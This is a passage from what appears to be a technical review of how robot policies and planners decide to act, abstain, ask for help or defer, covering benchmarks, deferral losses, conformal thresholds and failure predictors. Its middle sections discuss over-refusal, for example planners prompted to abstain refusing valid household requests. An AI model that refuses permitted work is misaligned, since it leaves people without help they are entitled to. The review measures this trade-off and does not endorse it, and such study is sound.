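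These rates somewhat overstate how poorly the planners perform. The standard prompt told each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task, and did not mention that it could abstain. Acting is also much more harmful in some categories than in others. Picking one of several similar blocks is often what a person would want, and pressing the button of a monitor that is already off does little harm.

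Planners abstained far more often when the prompt said that abstaining was acceptable and listed the situations that call for it. When Yeke and colleagues tested this on a subset of 1,000 instructions, the abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Adding worked examples brought the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. Kumaran and colleagues' language models also needed encouragement to abstain, so planners may often be able to recognise a bad instruction but not refuse it unless the prompt tells them they can.

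It is unclear how many valid requests the prompted planners would refuse, because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention. A planner that refused everything would score 100%. The list in the prompt also closely matches the benchmark's categories. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests in a household are invalid. A planner that abstains on 93.6% of those would stop about 47. If it also refused a tenth of the valid requests, it would wrongly refuse 95, about twice as many as it rightly stopped. The extra prompt included one example of a task the robot should carry out, which may limit such refusals, but measuring them requires a benchmark that includes valid requests.

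The models in this test date from early 2026 or earlier and have successors, so the exact rates may no longer apply. There do not seem to be published results for the successors on the same instructions.

Even a planner that is good at declining instructions protects the robot only if every instruction needs its approval before reaching the policy. If the planner forwards "put the wine bottle on the rack" when there is no bottle, the policy may complete a different task, as GR00T did.

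### Teaching refusal

GR00T's extra training data had no requests for absent objects, so its failure on them doesn't mean that policies can't learn to refuse such requests. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model on pairs of valid instructions and instructions that refer to missing objects or conditions. Their model detects the false premise, asks for clarification or offers a correction in words, and can then act on a plausible alternative. They report that it improved detection accuracy by 58.89% over the baselines and successful responses to false-premise instructions by 27.89%.

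This is good evidence that refusal is trainable when the data include the right kind of instruction and the model has an output for refusing. But recognising a missing object is probably one of the easier cases, since the planners in RoboAbstention also did best on it. A model that has learned to notice a missing bottle may still attempt other instructions it should refuse, such as painting the cabinet.

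Sometimes a robot can't tell from its first image whether a request is valid. If someone asks for a plate from the kitchen, the robot has to go there and look. People often misremember where things are. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants got an object's location wrong in about one of seven memory trials. The paper's benchmark sends simulated robots through scanned buildings to find an object in a named room. In half the cases the object isn't there, and the correct response is to report that it was not found.

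The researchers added this response to an existing navigation model and trained it to imitate suitable search paths. The model tended to give up too early, seeing about 70% of the objects in the target room on average. Demonstrations show where to look, but many different searches are reasonable, and the demonstrations don't mark when the robot has looked enough.

Su and colleagues then built a system in which a trained model finds the room and a language model directs the search inside it. This raised the share of objects seen to about 82%, but the final decisions remained poor. In rollouts that reached the right room, the six systems compared decided correctly between 47% and 66% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. The new system also sometimes reported an object missing when it was there. In 56% of those errors it had never reached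 the right room, and in another 31% it had trouble recognising the object. A robot's report that an object is missing may therefore reflect problems with its search more than what is in the kitchen.

A request can also be possible but forbidden, for instance because someone is resting a hand on the wine rack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, trained OpenVLA-OFT to refuse one task at a time, including putting the wine bottle on the rack. They let the original policy begin the task and then switched to the retrained one partway through, which exposed failures that a test from the starting position would have missed. Some retrained policies never turned on a forbidden stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in nearly every rollout when they took over after the task had begun. Others avoided putting the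 bottle on the rack by dropping it.

The researchers' own method changes every moment in the demonstrations of the forbidden task, including those in the middle, to zero arm movement and an unchanged gripper. The policy learns these responses together with the original movements for all other tasks. After a takeover, the retrained policy completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of rollouts, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and it dropped nothing. In the two suites where the researchers tracked the object, it moved an average of 3 cm, and success on the permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1%. A policy trained on the forbidden task alone held still but could no longer do anything else.

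The robot can therefore hold still in response to an instruction that looks like an ordinary task, even when the bottle is already in its gripper. But the engineer has to know the forbidden task in advance and have demonstrations of it, and can't do this for every strange request a household might make. Liu and colleagues also included only tasks where a scripted test had shown that freezing was safe. They point out that a robot holding something unstable may need to put it down or back away instead, and would have to learn those movements too.

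## Deferring to a person or another system

A robot that holds still leaves its task undone, so a confidence gate is often more useful when a person or another system can take over. Whether the robot should defer depends partly on how well that person or system would do the task, which the robot's confidence doesn't measure.

### Comparing the robot with its helper

Chow's rule gives withholding an action a fixed loss. The loss from deferring varies, because the helper can fail too, and more often in some situations than in others. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes it as a penalty for the helper's errors plus a fixed cost of consultation, $\beta$. Let a failure cost $C$ whoever causes it, and let the robot and the helper succeed in situation $x$ with probabilities $p_R(x)$ and $p_H(x)$. The robot should act if

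$$(1-p_R(x))\,C < (1-p_H(x))\,C + \beta, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p_R(x) > p_H(x) - \frac{\beta}{C}.$$

Suppose a robot has to put a wine bottle on a rack, where failure incurs a loss of 100 and calling a helper incurs a loss of 2. The robot has a 70% chance of success, and the only helper is a remote operator with a poor camera view and a 60% chance. The expected loss is 30 if the robot acts and 42 if it defers, including the loss from calling, so it should act. The next day the robot has a 95% chance of success, but a person in the room has a 99.9% chance. The expected loss is now 5 if the robot acts and 2.1 if it defers, so it should defer. No threshold on the robot's confidence can produce both decisions, because any threshold that lets it act at 70% also lets it act at 95%. If the task were instead to handle a towel, with the same chances of success but a loss of only 4 for failure,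 the robot should act on both days.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) called this problem learning to defer and compared it with rejection learning, in which a model declines difficult cases without considering who will handle them. At every deferral rate, the model that had learned to defer was more accurate because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. The best combinations of model and decision-maker also did better than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

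Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system with a single loss. It needs only a record of the helper's decisions. In one common form, the network has an extra output for "defer" alongside its usual labels, and its loss on a case with correct label $y$ is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{helper correct}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

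where each $s$ is an output probability. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second rewards deferring in cases that the helper got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss leads to the best rule for when to defer.

The "defer" output is hard to interpret, though. At the minimum of the training loss, it equals $p_H/(1+p_H)$, so an engineer can recover the helper's success rate as $s_{\text{defer}}/(1-s_{\text{defer}})$. But an imperfectly trained network can easily output 0.6, which would imply that the helper succeeds 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, instead use a separate yes-or-no output for each label and one for the helper. They warn that this could work less well when data are scarce or some outcomes are rare, as failures often are in robot records. *Mastering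 Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several helpers with different costs, which would suit a robot that can call either a resident or a remote operator.

A robot could use these methods only with records of how the helper performs in the same situations. Most of the robot systems described below assume that the helper is right, or at least better than the robot, and none estimates the helper's chance of success case by case.

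### Asking when several plans remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan in words. The model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks an option by its letter, and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters serve as its confidence.

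The researchers decide when the robot should ask by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that converts scores of any quality into sets of options that contain the right one at a chosen rate. They label the right option in 400 sample scenarios and record the probability the model gave it. For a target of 85%, they use the highest cut-off that the right option reached in at least 341 of the 400. In practice, they make the target slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the samples they might have drawn. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and there are two bottles on the table. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both reach the cut-off, and the robot asks which one is meant. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, only the first does, and the robot acts.

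The robot is guaranteed to succeed in at least 85% of new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the samples. This guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. In one test, GPT-3.5 matched another language model's rate of correct plans but needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the other model.

However, the guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly and that the robot can carry out any plan. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with an 85% target chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, compared with 51% without help. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. In a food-sorting task with several steps and a 75% target, it asked at least once in 92% of trials.

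The guarantee also does not limit selective risk, because it counts scenarios in which a person chose the plan. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of scenarios, and an 85% success target permits failures in 15% of all scenarios. If all those failures occurred when the robot acted alone, it would be wrong 45% of the time it did so.

### Questions about the task and help with the movement

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples ten possible motions from the policy, and a learned world model predicts what the camera would see during each one. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words, and a second one, the verifier, chooses among the descriptions or picks "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces a set of options, as in KnowNo:

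- If the set holds one motion, the robot carries it out.
- If it holds several options, the robot asks what the person wants.
- If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movement, and the corrections become training data for a small additional policy.

The verifier was often overconfident. Suppose somebody asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions put it in the right-hand hole. The verifier tends to approve, although the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal{L}$ and estimate their probabilities, and then judge each option $y$ under each intention:

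$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L}).$$

If the verifier gives left-handedness a probability of 0.1, "none of the above" now gets about 0.1 instead of nearly zero. Conformal prediction can compensate for an overconfident verifier even without this change, but its prediction sets become so large that the robot asks for help too often.

The researchers tested the system by giving a robot arm 20 ambiguous instructions for putting a cup in one of two bins. An earlier system with an uncalibrated verifier chose a wrong motion in eight trials and succeeded in ten. The new system chose a wrong motion in two and succeeded in 13, and in the other five it rightly asked for help with the movement. After training on the corrections, it succeeded in 16 trials but chose a wrong motion in four. With so few trials, that increase in wrong motions could easily be chance.

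The system also needed less physical help than methods based only on the movement. People intervened in 6% of steps on the cup task, compared with 16% when the robot called for help whenever several policies disagreed about the action, even if the disagreement was harmless. Each question to the user counts as a single step in the 6% figure, which is reasonable if answering takes a few seconds. The statistical guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct, and coverage was somewhat lower on a task that required inserting a block precisely.

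### Putting a price on each mistake

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, sets the thresholds from the costs of different errors. The system decides whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, using this table of losses:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The system estimates the probability that the instruction belongs to each column and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe, the expected loss is 2 for executing it, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. It would execute only if the probability of "clear" exceeded 18/19, or about 95%. If the instruction might be ambiguous rather than unsafe, 83% is enough. An operator who considers unsafe actions worse can raise the loss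 of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction without retraining anything.

Derner also works out that a question is worthwhile only if the loss from asking it, plus the expected loss from the decision after the reply, is less than the lower of the expected losses from executing and refusing immediately. This is close to the comparison in learning to defer, because it includes what happens after the robot asks.

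CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression fitted on 432 labelled household instructions then combines the answers. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss over six model configurations was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that stated the loss table and asked for the best action, and 0.83 for a plain prompt. In two new robot settings, its loss was 0.05, about the same as that of a conformal rule fitted on the same household data.

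In tests that used written scenes and no robot, CATWAY chose to execute none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration, even after a scripted person insisted. The plain prompt did almost as well on the first decision, choosing to execute only one across all six configurations. CATWAY was also more hesitant about clear household instructions, choosing to execute 72% of them, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

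Derner's results show a problem with using agreement among samples as confidence. The ten classifications were unanimous for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the configuration, so the vote alone could seldom separate a fairly safe case from a very safe one. To avoid probabilities of zero, the system adds a small constant $\nu$ to each count, so ten votes for "clear" give a probability of $(10+\nu)/(10+4\nu)$. With the losses above, the robot executes the instruction if $\nu$ is below 5/12 and asks if $\nu$ is above it. The fitted value was slightly above 5/12 for two of the six configurations, so a gate that used only the vote never executed a clear instruction in those two. The graded ratings fixed this. A robot policy whose sampled actions are nearly identical could cause the same problem.

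### Passing control to a slower system

The helper can also be another machine, or the same model given more time. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) lets a robot start immediately, think first or decline the task. To choose, the system measures how far the model's internal features for the first camera image and the instruction are from clusters of features from successful rollouts. It does not use action probabilities. A small network converts the distance into one of the three decisions. If the decision is to think, the vision-language part of the policy describes the scene and suggests subgoals, and the system adds this text to the instruction and measures the distance again. The robot acts only if the case now looks familiar.

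The researchers tested SmolVLA and $\pi_0$ on 1,440 simulated rollouts, most of them with altered objects, positions or tasks. The gate rejected 682, of which 641 would have failed. According to the published success rates, about 7% of the rollouts it allowed failed, compared with 56% of all rollouts without the gate. On a real robot arm, it rejected 40 of 90 rollouts, of which 34 would have failed. Of the 50 it allowed, 48 succeeded.

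These are some of the best results for any gate on a VLA model, but the test was relatively easy. About 63% of the simulated refusals came from two kinds of change under which the policies almost always failed, so recognising the kind of change was nearly enough to get those refusals right. The gate also decides only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot respond if somebody moves the bottle halfway through the task.

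*Calibrating World Action Models* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding at every action chunk whether a robot policy should keep control. World action models are robot policies that build on video prediction. Li and colleagues added a small component that uses the model's internal features to estimate its chance of completing the task. They trained this component on rollouts labelled as successes or failures. When the estimate drops below a threshold, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra takes over. It locates objects in three dimensions and grasps, places or sweeps them. Control returns to the policy once the estimate is 0.05 above the threshold, a margin that prevents rapid switching.

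On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the policy alone succeeded 39.8% of the time and the agent alone 88.4%. When the agent handled 30% of the chunks, the success rate was 74.5%, with 57.6% fewer failures than the policy alone. Calling the agent equally often but at random reduced failures by only 16.3%. With both, a rollout averaged 31 seconds, compared with 17 for the policy alone and 95 for the agent alone. On three tasks with a real arm, the combination raised the success rate from 44% to 82%.

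The system does not estimate how well the agent would do in each case, but that hardly matters here. Under conditions where the policy usually failed, it succeeded 3.1% of the time and the agent 82.4%. Where the policy was already good, it succeeded 90.8% of the time and the agent 96.5%. The agent's success rate was higher in both groups and varied much less than the policy's, so how much a takeover would help depended largely on the policy's chance of success.

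*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) examines deferral when the confidence score or the helper is weaker, using the video game Doom, not a robot. For each of 600 questions, small, fast models chose a command, such as attacking or opening a door. A slower reasoning model answered the 30% of questions on which they were least confident. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of its confidence | Gain over deferring at random |
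|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (base) | 56% | 0.89 | 15 points |
| Laya (typed decisions) | 59% | 0.77 | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | −2 points |

The four models were about equally accurate, but deferring by confidence clearly beat deferring at random only for the two whose confidence was informative. Across nine models, each tested with two orders of the options, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain from deferral was 0.87. The base Laya model's confidence was useful for deferral even though it mostly reflected the kind of situation. It was high in fights, which the model handled well, and low near exits, which it handled badly, but within each kind of situation it predicted errors no better than chance.

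Another model, trained on the game, was right 86% of the time, and its confidence was a good indicator of which answers were right (AUROC 0.86). But passing 30% of the decisions to the reasoning model, which was right only 69% of the time, lowered accuracy to 84%. The reasoning model was not accurate enough on the low-confidence questions to improve on the original answers.

### When the helper takes over mid-task

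In the Doom questions, the helper had unlimited time and received the same question as the fast model, but a helper who takes over from a robot starts from whatever situation the robot has left. Suppose a person racks the bottle successfully 99.9% of the time from the start, but only 80% of the time once the bottle is slipping at the edge of the rack. If the robot still has an 85% chance of success at that point, it should continue, even though the person was the better choice earlier. An engineer therefore needs to know the helper's success rate from the states in which handovers occur.

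Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that held a brush by the tip of its handle, so that it drooped and slipped. The agent had to take over, lay the brush down and grasp it again nearer the middle before the policy could sweep up the rubbish. The researchers also trained the policy on the agent's movements during takeovers so that it could work without a helper. This raised its success rate under the hardest conditions from 3.1% to 42.4%. Training on an equal number of action chunks from tasks that the agent had performed from the beginning raised it only to 27.8%, apparently because the agent seldom got into the same difficulties as the policy.

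Help may also arrive too late. Bailo let the game continue while the reasoning model thought, and in the versions that followed the model's plans for longer, a typical plan started from an image that was 9 to 29 seconds old. No version reached the exit of the level. When the same gate triggered a fixed command to explore instead, the player covered as much ground as with the plans but died more often. A robot arm holding nothing can usually wait for an answer, but a slipping bottle will hit the floor long before a remote operator looks at the camera image.

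Waiting has its own risks. A robot that stops in a doorway may block somebody's way out, and one that is holding a hot pan over a child is still dangerous when it stops moving.

### When many robots ask at once

People who supervise a fleet can be overwhelmed if the same event confuses many robots. Suppose three people support 100 robots, each robot asks one question an hour, and each question takes a minute to answer. That is 100 minutes of work an hour, which three people can manage. If something then makes every robot ask a question after every six minutes of work, the helpers can answer only three questions a minute, which keeps about 18 robots working. The other 82 stand still, and each waits about 27 minutes for an answer.

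On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes put questions to a team of human "fleet response" agents, as Insurance Journal explains in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

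*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

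Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times, so it is unclear how much of the congestion the backlog caused. Waymo also doesn't explain what triggers a request, and its cars don't run VLA policies. But the incident is a documented case in which asking for confirmation, a sensible precaution for one vehicle, caused trouble when many vehicles did it at once.

The company paused its service during the outage and told the cars to pull over. It says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it is now giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

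A long queue for help raises $\beta$, the loss from consultation in the deferral formula. Suppose a failure has a loss of 100 and the helper succeeds 99.9% of the time. A robot should then act above a success probability of about 98% if consultation has a loss of 2, but above about 80% if waiting raises that loss to 20. A fleet could therefore lower its threshold as the queue grows. However, a power cut that lengthens the queue is also a distribution shift, so an engineer would need evidence from earlier outages that robots still succeed about 80% of the time when they estimate an 80% chance of success.

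## Success predictors and independent checks

If policy confidence is a poor way to decide whether a robot should act, an engineer can train a separate model to predict whether a rollout will succeed. The prediction still needs a threshold, and some methods of setting one provide a statistical guarantee. But an accurate prediction of success doesn't show that a movement is permitted or physically safe, so a robot that works near people also needs other checks.

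### Estimating success from familiarity

Huang and colleagues' VLAConf estimates a rollout's chance of success from how closely the rollout resembles successful demonstrations. It uses the policy's internal features instead of its action probabilities, so it also works with flow-matching policies. It leaves the policy's weights and movements unchanged.

To measure familiarity, the researchers train a small network on a task that looks pointless. They give every step of every demonstration its own list of random numbers, each +1 or −1, and train the network to predict the list from the policy's features and the robot's position and gripper readings. If a situation appears only once, the network can memorise its list, so every output is +1 or −1. If it appears $n$ times with $n$ different lists, the best prediction is their average, in which the positive and negative numbers mostly cancel:

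$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} c_r\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n},$$

where $c_r$ is the random number from list $r$. The average squared output is therefore 1 for a situation that appears once and about 0.01 for one that appears 100 times, so a large output marks an unfamiliar situation. The formula doesn't cover situations that never appear in the demonstrations. For those, the method relies on the network's outputs staying large.

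The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the lift. With OpenVLA-OFT as the policy, including the step number improved the Brier score partway through the rollout from 0.166 to 0.107.

VLAConf turns familiarity into a probability of success by combining the scores so far, for example by averaging them, and passing the result through a Platt scaling curve. It fits the curve's two parameters on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, and constrains the slope so that a less familiar rollout never gets a higher probability of success.

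The table compares VLAConf on $\pi_{0.5}$ with the constant forecast described earlier and two other methods, averaged over three LIBERO suites.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the policy's features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, another measure of familiarity | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
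| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf has the worst ECE of the four but is by far the best at ranking failures. The logistic regression learned from the same labelled rollouts, so outcome labels alone don't explain the difference.

VLAConf also did better than action probabilities, mainly after the robot started moving. Partway through the rollout on OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.176 for average token probability and 0.165 for Zollo and Zemel's method of averaging over rephrased instructions. A constant forecast would have scored about 0.17. VLAConf took 65 milliseconds per estimate, while the rephrasing method took 713. Before the first movement, however, VLAConf scored 0.161, only slightly better than the constant forecast, so a gate that decides once, at the first image, would miss most of VLAConf's benefit.

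### Handing over the riskiest rollouts

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the estimate could be used to decide when a robot needs help. In 300 LIBERO-Goal rollouts, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 88.7% of the time on its own. They then allowed at most one handoff per rollout, in which a stronger policy took over for up to four action chunks and then returned control. When they used VLAConf to choose which 10% of rollouts got a handoff, the success rate rose to 94.7% and failures fell from 34 to 16. Handoffs in a random 9% of rollouts left 31 failures.

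This is decent evidence that the score identifies rollouts worth helping, but a working robot couldn't have made the same choices. The rollouts were ranked by the highest risk each one reached from start to finish, which can't be known partway through a task. More help also didn't always improve results, as the success rate fell to 92.0% when VLAConf triggered handoffs in 30% of rollouts. The drop could be chance, or interrupting a rollout that is going well could sometimes make it fail.

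The results on a physical arm are less encouraging. The robot placed a cup in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53 and folded a towel in 24 of 48. VLAConf's Brier scores on these tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always predicting each task's success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because the success rates weren't known beforehand, but VLAConf showed no gain in accuracy over it on any of the three tasks.

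The method also assumes that the robot succeeds in the situations that are familiar to it, which may not be true of a wet bottle. On versions of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, VLAConf's probabilities remained accurate, but only after the researchers refitted the curve on labelled rollouts from each altered suite. This is little evidence that the probabilities would be accurate after a change the researchers didn't know about.

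### Why the best forecast is the policy's value function

Consider all the rollouts that share the same history up to some moment, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of them eventually succeed. If a predictor gives each of them a success probability of $f$, its average squared error is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $f = p$. The best forecast is therefore $p$, the chance of success if the current policy continues from here, which is the policy's value function. A better policy would have a higher $p$ in the same position, so an engineer who updates the policy should also retrain or at least recheck the predictor.

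The equality lets engineers borrow training methods from reinforcement learning. The obvious way to train a predictor is to push its forecast at every step toward the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, use temporal-difference learning instead. It relies on the fact that the chance of success now equals the average chance of success one step later. The loss for a rollout with history $h_t$ at step $t$, final step $T$ and outcome $y$ is

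$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f(h_t)-\bar{f}(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f(h_T)-y\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar{f}$ is a slightly older copy of the predictor, which keeps the training target from shifting at every update. Only the last forecast learns directly from the outcome. Each earlier one learns from the forecast that follows it.

Suppose the training data contain one rollout in which the arm approached the bottle from an odd angle, got a normal grip and then dropped the bottle near the rack. Training on outcomes alone teaches the predictor that the odd approach leads to failure. Temporal-difference learning instead uses the predictor's estimate for the normal grip as the target for the approach, and that estimate is close to 0.95 if 95 of 100 other rollouts with the same grip succeeded. But if the predictor is wrong about the grip, it will also be wrong about every approach that leads to it.

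Temporal-difference learning helped most clearly when predictors used only the policy's action probabilities. On unseen tasks, it improved both the Brier score and the AUROC in all five combinations of policy and robot. For UniVLA, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.70. For OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm, the Brier score fell from 0.344 to 0.192. The improvement is useful when a company sells access to a policy without revealing its internal features.

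Temporal-difference learning had mixed results for predictors that read internal features, as SAFE does. For a network without memory of earlier steps, the Brier score improved in five of six settings, but the AUROC fell in all six. For a network with memory, the AUROC rose in three settings and fell in three. AUROC measures ranking, which matters more to an engineer who sets the threshold from past outcomes, so temporal-difference learning is not a clear improvement for these predictors.

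A value estimate can also help a robot choose between actions, at least in environments like those the predictor was trained in. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten actions at each step, simulated the next moment for each, and carried out the one with the highest estimate. On three unseen tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 55% of the time with this method, compared with 50% when the predictor had learned from outcomes alone. The method needs a simulator that runs one step ahead of the robot, which is hard to provide in a real kitchen.

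### Conformal thresholds and the errors they bound

KnowNo used conformal prediction to find the plans that a robot should still consider. Engineers can use the same technique to set an alarm threshold from the highest risk score in each of $n$ successful rollouts. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful rollouts, they sort these maxima and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, with

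$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

Suppose nine successful rollouts of the wine bottle task have highest risk scores of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.62, and the engineer accepts false alarms in 20% of successes. Then $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.41. If a tenth success comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm is 20%. For a limit of 5%, $k$ would be 10, so nine rollouts aren't enough to set a threshold.

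The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, and covers the whole rollout. The guaranteed rate is an average over the sets of nine rollouts the engineer might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a worse rate.

However, the calculation doesn't use failed rollouts, so its guarantee doesn't cover them. If every rollout that ended with a broken bottle had a highest risk of 0.10, the gate would stop none of them, and the guarantee about false alarms would still hold.

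### Thresholds that vary over time

Normal risk scores vary during a task, as confidence did in Zollo and Zemel's halting rule, and a single threshold does not account for this. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which sets a separate threshold for each moment. Each threshold is the average score of successful rollouts at that moment plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margins so that the score of a new successful rollout stays below the thresholds throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

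FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure. Its most consistent score comes from a flow model trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce larger noise than familiar ones. The score might share the weakness of the image generators described earlier and rate a covered camera as safe.

Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two towel tasks with a real two-armed robot, using the best of several scores in each setting. Some alarms came with the failure instead of before it. In one simulated task, the score crossed the threshold as a part slipped out of the gripper, too late for a gate to prevent the failure.

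Conformal guarantees assume that new successes resemble the recorded ones. If a new lamp raised every score in the wine bottle example by 0.25, seven of the nine successful rollouts would exceed the threshold of 0.41, and the false-alarm rate would be nearer 80% than 20%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect on the real robot when they crumpled the towel at the start and added a spatula, or swapped in a green towel. Thresholds from the original conditions flagged most rollouts as failures, including many that succeeded. They suggest that even the successful rollouts were slower and jerkier than before. New thresholds helped, but setting them required successful rollouts under the new conditions. A shift can also lower the scores. The gate would then miss more failures, and no rise in false alarms would warn the engineer.

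### Bounding missed failures as well

To limit missed failures, an engineer needs examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLA-TuG, a small network that predicts failure from a policy's internal features. A Gemini model labelled the point in each failed rollout's video when the mistake became apparent. The network learned only from the steps up to that point, so that it would recognise what comes before a failure rather than what a failed attempt looks like.

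The method uses recorded rollouts to test whether a proposed threshold keeps the false alarm rate below one limit and the share of failures caught before the mistake above another. It accepts the threshold only if it passes a strict statistical test for each limit, which gives 90% assurance that it meets both under the same conditions. For example, with 80 successful rollouts and a 20% limit on false alarms, it accepts a threshold only if at most six rollouts set off an alarm. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, so the engineer learns before using the robot that the predictor isn't good enough.

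Podolinsky and colleagues tried this in 14 runs, which differed in their random seed or in how simulated tasks were split into seen and unseen. With false alarms limited to 20%, the highest early-detection rate the method could guarantee in at least half of the runs was 35%, for which it returned a threshold in seven runs. Both bounds held in all seven on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false-alarm bound held in five and the early-detection bound in four. With false alarms limited to 10%, the method returned no threshold in any run.

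The paper's headline result is that the bounds held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks. The 86% represents six of seven runs and applies only to the false-alarm bound at the two most favourable settings. It excludes runs in which the method returned no threshold. Across the settings that produced thresholds, the false-alarm bound held in 40% to 86% of the runs that returned one, and the early-detection bound held in 57% to 90%.

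Ordinary conformal thresholds stayed within the same false-alarm limits in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. Much of VLA-TuG's advantage comes from its more conservative thresholds. At the 20% limit, they led to false alarms in only about 10% of successes on seen tasks, so the rate was still under the limit when it rose to 15.5% on unseen ones. The ordinary thresholds' rate rose from 19% to 37%, but they caught 62% of failures early, compared with 37% for VLA-TuG.

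If a robot fails in 20 of 100 rollouts and VLA-TuG's average rates on unseen tasks apply, the gate stops about seven of the failures and 12 of the successes. About 13 of the remaining 81 rollouts fail, so the selective risk falls from 20% to about 16%. This is a modest reduction for the loss of 12 successes, and the remaining risk is still far too high for handling a fragile bottle.

The two bounds also limit how often an alarm is wrong. If failures make up a share $\pi_F$ of rollouts, $\alpha$ is the largest allowed false-alarm rate and $\beta$ is the smallest allowed detection rate, then

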